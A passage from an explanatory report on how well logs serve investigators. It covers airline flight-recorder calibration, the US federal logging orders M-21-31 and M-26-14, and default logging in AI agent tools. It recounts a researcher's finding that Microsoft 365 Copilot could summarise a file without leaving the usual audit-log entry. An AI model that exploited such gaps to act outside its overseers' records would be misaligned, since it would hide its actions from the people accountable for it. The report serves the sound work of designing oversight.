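The BEA chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they show that serious faults happen but not how often. A survey of 20 French airlines in the same study gives a better idea.

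| Practice | Airlines, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Had complete decoding documents for the whole fleet | 11 |
| Had filed documents with the regional aviation authority | 7 |
| Analysed data from routine flights, at least sometimes | 17 |
| Did so systematically | 9 |
| Calibrated the whole chain from sensor to recording | 0 |

Calibration means giving a sensor a known input and checking the recorded value against it. An engineer might set an aileron, the surface on the wing that rolls an aircraft, to 15 degrees and check that the recorder shows 15 degrees, to within two degrees. The BEA describes an accident inquiry in which a faulty circuit card had made several recorded values wrong by two to three degrees, an error that regular calibration could have revealed. ICAO's standards called for this test every five years, but European rules did not require it.

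The BEA suggests that routine analysis helps airlines find faults in their recordings. Ten of the 11 airlines with complete documents did some analysis, compared with seven of the other nine. With so few airlines, this is weak evidence that analysis leads to better documents, particularly since the larger airlines tended both to do analysis and to have better documents.

One of the BEA's cases also shows how routine analysis can miss an obvious fault. Over one summer, the exhaust temperature of one type of engine in an airline's fleet repeatedly exceeded its maximum. The airline was systematically analysing its flight data but never found an excessive value, because the conversion equation was wrong and the recorded temperatures were far too low. An analysis that looks only for temperatures above a limit can't detect this kind of error. Somebody noticed it by chance, when the recordings showed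 about 700 °C at take-off instead of the usual 950 °C or so.

AIN's *NTSB concerned about FDR samplings* (2007) reported a new fault in newer equipment, the units that collect data for the recorder on several regional jets. These units also supplied the cockpit's electronic displays, and their programming did not update the recorder's data at the required rate. A recorder could therefore store the right number of readings each second even though some of them repeated an old value. The NTSB asked the FAA to survey every model of aircraft that carried a recorder.

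The BEA recommended that regulators require each recorder to store its own decoding information, so that investigators could still read the data if an airline lost its paperwork. An AI agent's log could likewise include a description of its fields.

### The federal order to log for investigations

In August 2021 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-21-31, which ordered federal agencies to improve their security logs. The order followed the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers used a compromised software update to enter government networks. It is the closest software equivalent to a logging mandate for AI agents, since its stated purpose was to help the government investigate cyber incidents.

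The order graded agencies from tier 0 ("not effective") to tier 3 ("advanced") by what they recorded, in what format and how long they kept it. OMB gave agencies one year to reach tier 1, 18 months to reach tier 2 and two years to reach tier 3.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, found that only three of 23 civilian agencies had reached tier 3 by the August 2023 deadline. Three more were at tier 1, and the other 17 were at tier 0. Those 17 included the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency, CISA, was helping other agencies comply.

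These counts make the logs look worse than they were, because an agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements. One official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of those requirements and still counted as tier 0. An investigator there might have found nearly everything the order asked for.

Agencies still fell short, mainly because of money and the volume of logs. GAO reports that 17 agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources and 17 needed more storage. Twelve had gaps in their technology or old systems that were hard to adapt, and eight lacked staff. One agency was collecting about 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70. Another estimated that compliance would take more than nine years unless it got enough money for contractors. Two of the three agencies that succeeded, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration,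 credited work they had begun before the order.

GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully meet the requirements. In May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open, because the agencies had not provided enough evidence of compliance. Some may have come close to complying, but GAO does not give a later count of agencies at each tier.

OMB then replaced the order on 22 May with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). Russell Vought, OMB's director, wrote that the old order had "improved foundational capabilities across agencies", but that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. His praise is fairly credible, because he was cancelling the previous administration's policy and had little reason to flatter it.

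The new memorandum requires agencies to collect logs that help investigators establish who performed an operation, how an attacker got in and moved between systems, and how much data an incident affected. Progress will be measured by the percentage of systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished should no longer score zero, as one did before.

But an agency could reach the required grade under the new scheme without keeping logs searchable for as long as it must. Vought requires logs to be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year, while the "advanced" level, which agencies must reach, requires only three months of searchable logs.

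CISA published the detailed guidance in August. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that the guidance warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident. The data may arrive too late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps, or consist of summaries that are inadequate for close analysis. The guidance includes a checklist for testing whether a logging plan works in practice.

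Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized the change. He told CyberScoop (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*) that cancelling the old order before the new guidance existed would give agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. Agencies have until about December 2026 to reach the lowest level, so it is too early to compare results under the two systems.

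### What agent tools record by default

No regulator has published a comparable count for AI agents. Most of the available evidence covers what products record by default, which matters because many deployers, particularly small ones, will not change the settings.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard that lets programs report their activity in a common format, and many agent tools support it. Its conventions for generative AI cover details like the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. As of 2025, the conventions were that software should not record system instructions, users' messages, the model's output, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the customer turned this on. A company that installed a tool that followed these conventions and kept the default settings would get a log of events but no transcript.

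The default protects privacy, which matters because many employees can often search the contents of monitoring systems. But the default leaves out almost everything that Ezell and colleagues would use to identify what an agent got wrong.

By contrast, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents in 2025 recorded the model's inputs and outputs and the tool calls by default, although developers could exclude sensitive content. Organisations with zero-retention contracts could not use this tracing, so they had to arrange their own records or go without. Companies do not appear to publish how many agent runs fall under such contracts.

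A log may also omit an event it is supposed to record. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the audit log did not contain the usual record that it had accessed the file. An employee about to leave a company could have collected confidential information this way without creating the usual record.

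Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025. Korman published an account of it and complained that the company did not intend to notify customers. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem a year earlier. The old logs are the main concern for an investigator, because the fix could not restore entries that the system never made, and nothing in the logs would show that entries are missing.

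The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which university researchers published in February 2026, covers a wider range of products, with 30 prominent agents. For 12 of them, the researchers found no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business products, they could not tell from public information whether customers could see a record of an individual run. Some of those products may keep good records that their makers do not describe, so the index is better evidence about disclosure than about the logs themselves.

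Surveys by companies that sell monitoring tools report better results. LangChain, which makes software for building and monitoring agents, reported in late 2025 that 89% of respondents had some way to observe their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps. People who answer such a survey are probably already interested in the subject, and nobody checked their logs. The BEA's survey of airlines had a similar weakness because it relied largely on the airlines' own answers, but the BEA also had evidence from cases in which investigators tried to use the recordings.

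### Do records drift towards what the checker tests?

Two well-known theories predict that a logging mandate will produce records that pass inspection but are of little use to investigators. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine the quality of work directly, so they examine an organisation's system of controls instead, and the organisation learns to produce what they can examine. A company might, for example, have a flawless procedure for reviewing logs that contain nothing useful.

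Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to vague laws against discrimination. Many created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people. Edelman calls these "symbolic structures". She and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without asking how well they worked. On this account, regulated organisations gradually come to define what the law means.

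Several of the measurements fit these theories, though each also has a simpler explanation.

| Measurement | Gap between the check and the need | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| French recorder survey | No airline did full calibration, which European rules did not require | Cost, and little knowledge of recorders |
| Audit trail error rate | The published rate counts only errors that the system can detect | No automatic check can compare every report with reality |
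| M-21-31 tiers | The tiers graded the collection of logs, not the success of investigations | Major investigations are too rare to grade agencies by |
| M-26-14 grades | The required grade asks for half the searchable period that the rule sets | A drafting mistake |

The BEA describes a case in which a contractor tested an aircraft's recording system two days before an event in 2002. Six parameters, including the positions of the rudder and the elevator, turned out to be invalid, and none of them had been on the contractor's list. The contractor had also looked at only about an hour of data, too little to reveal that recordings of recent flights overlapped with older ones. The airline could show an inspector a recent test even though the recorder was of little use to an investigator.

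Symbolic compliance explains the M-21-31 results much less well. Of 23 agencies, 17 admitted to being at tier 0, and one of those may have had nearly complete highest-priority logs. If agencies had been good at symbolic compliance, most would have claimed tier 3 while keeping poor logs. The 17 agencies fell short because they lacked the money and storage to do what the order required. Symbolic compliance doesn't explain the UBS case either, since a bank that wanted only to appear compliant would not have sent 49 million unnecessary reports.

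The evidence therefore supports the claim that faults survive where nobody looks for them, which is more modest than Power's or Edelman's claim. To show that records come to favour the features that are checked, researchers would have to find that unchecked features got worse after checking began. None of these measurements compares the same records before and after that point.

Records improved most clearly where the check resembled an investigator's use of them and the person who found the fault needed the record to be right. A broker's report to the Consolidated Audit Trail has to match another broker's, and an investigator would follow the same link between them. European supervisors notice errors in transaction reports as they work with them. In aviation, the NTSB's failed readouts led to specific demands for more parameters and better data.

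A regulator could test an AI agent's log by giving the agent a known document. To make the test more like an investigation, the regulator could then ask someone who has only the log to work out what happened. Korman's experiment with Copilot was a simple test of this kind, and it revealed a fault that inspecting the log alone would probably have missed.

Nobody can yet measure the quality of logs made under Article 12, because the duty does not apply before December 2027. Some companies may start early, but they will probably keep better logs than companies that wait. Edelman's theory will be worth testing once the duty applies, since Article 12 is as open to interpretation as the laws she studied. In her studies, judges came to defer to employers' procedures over decades, whereas EU law builds in a form of deference from the start through harmonised standards.
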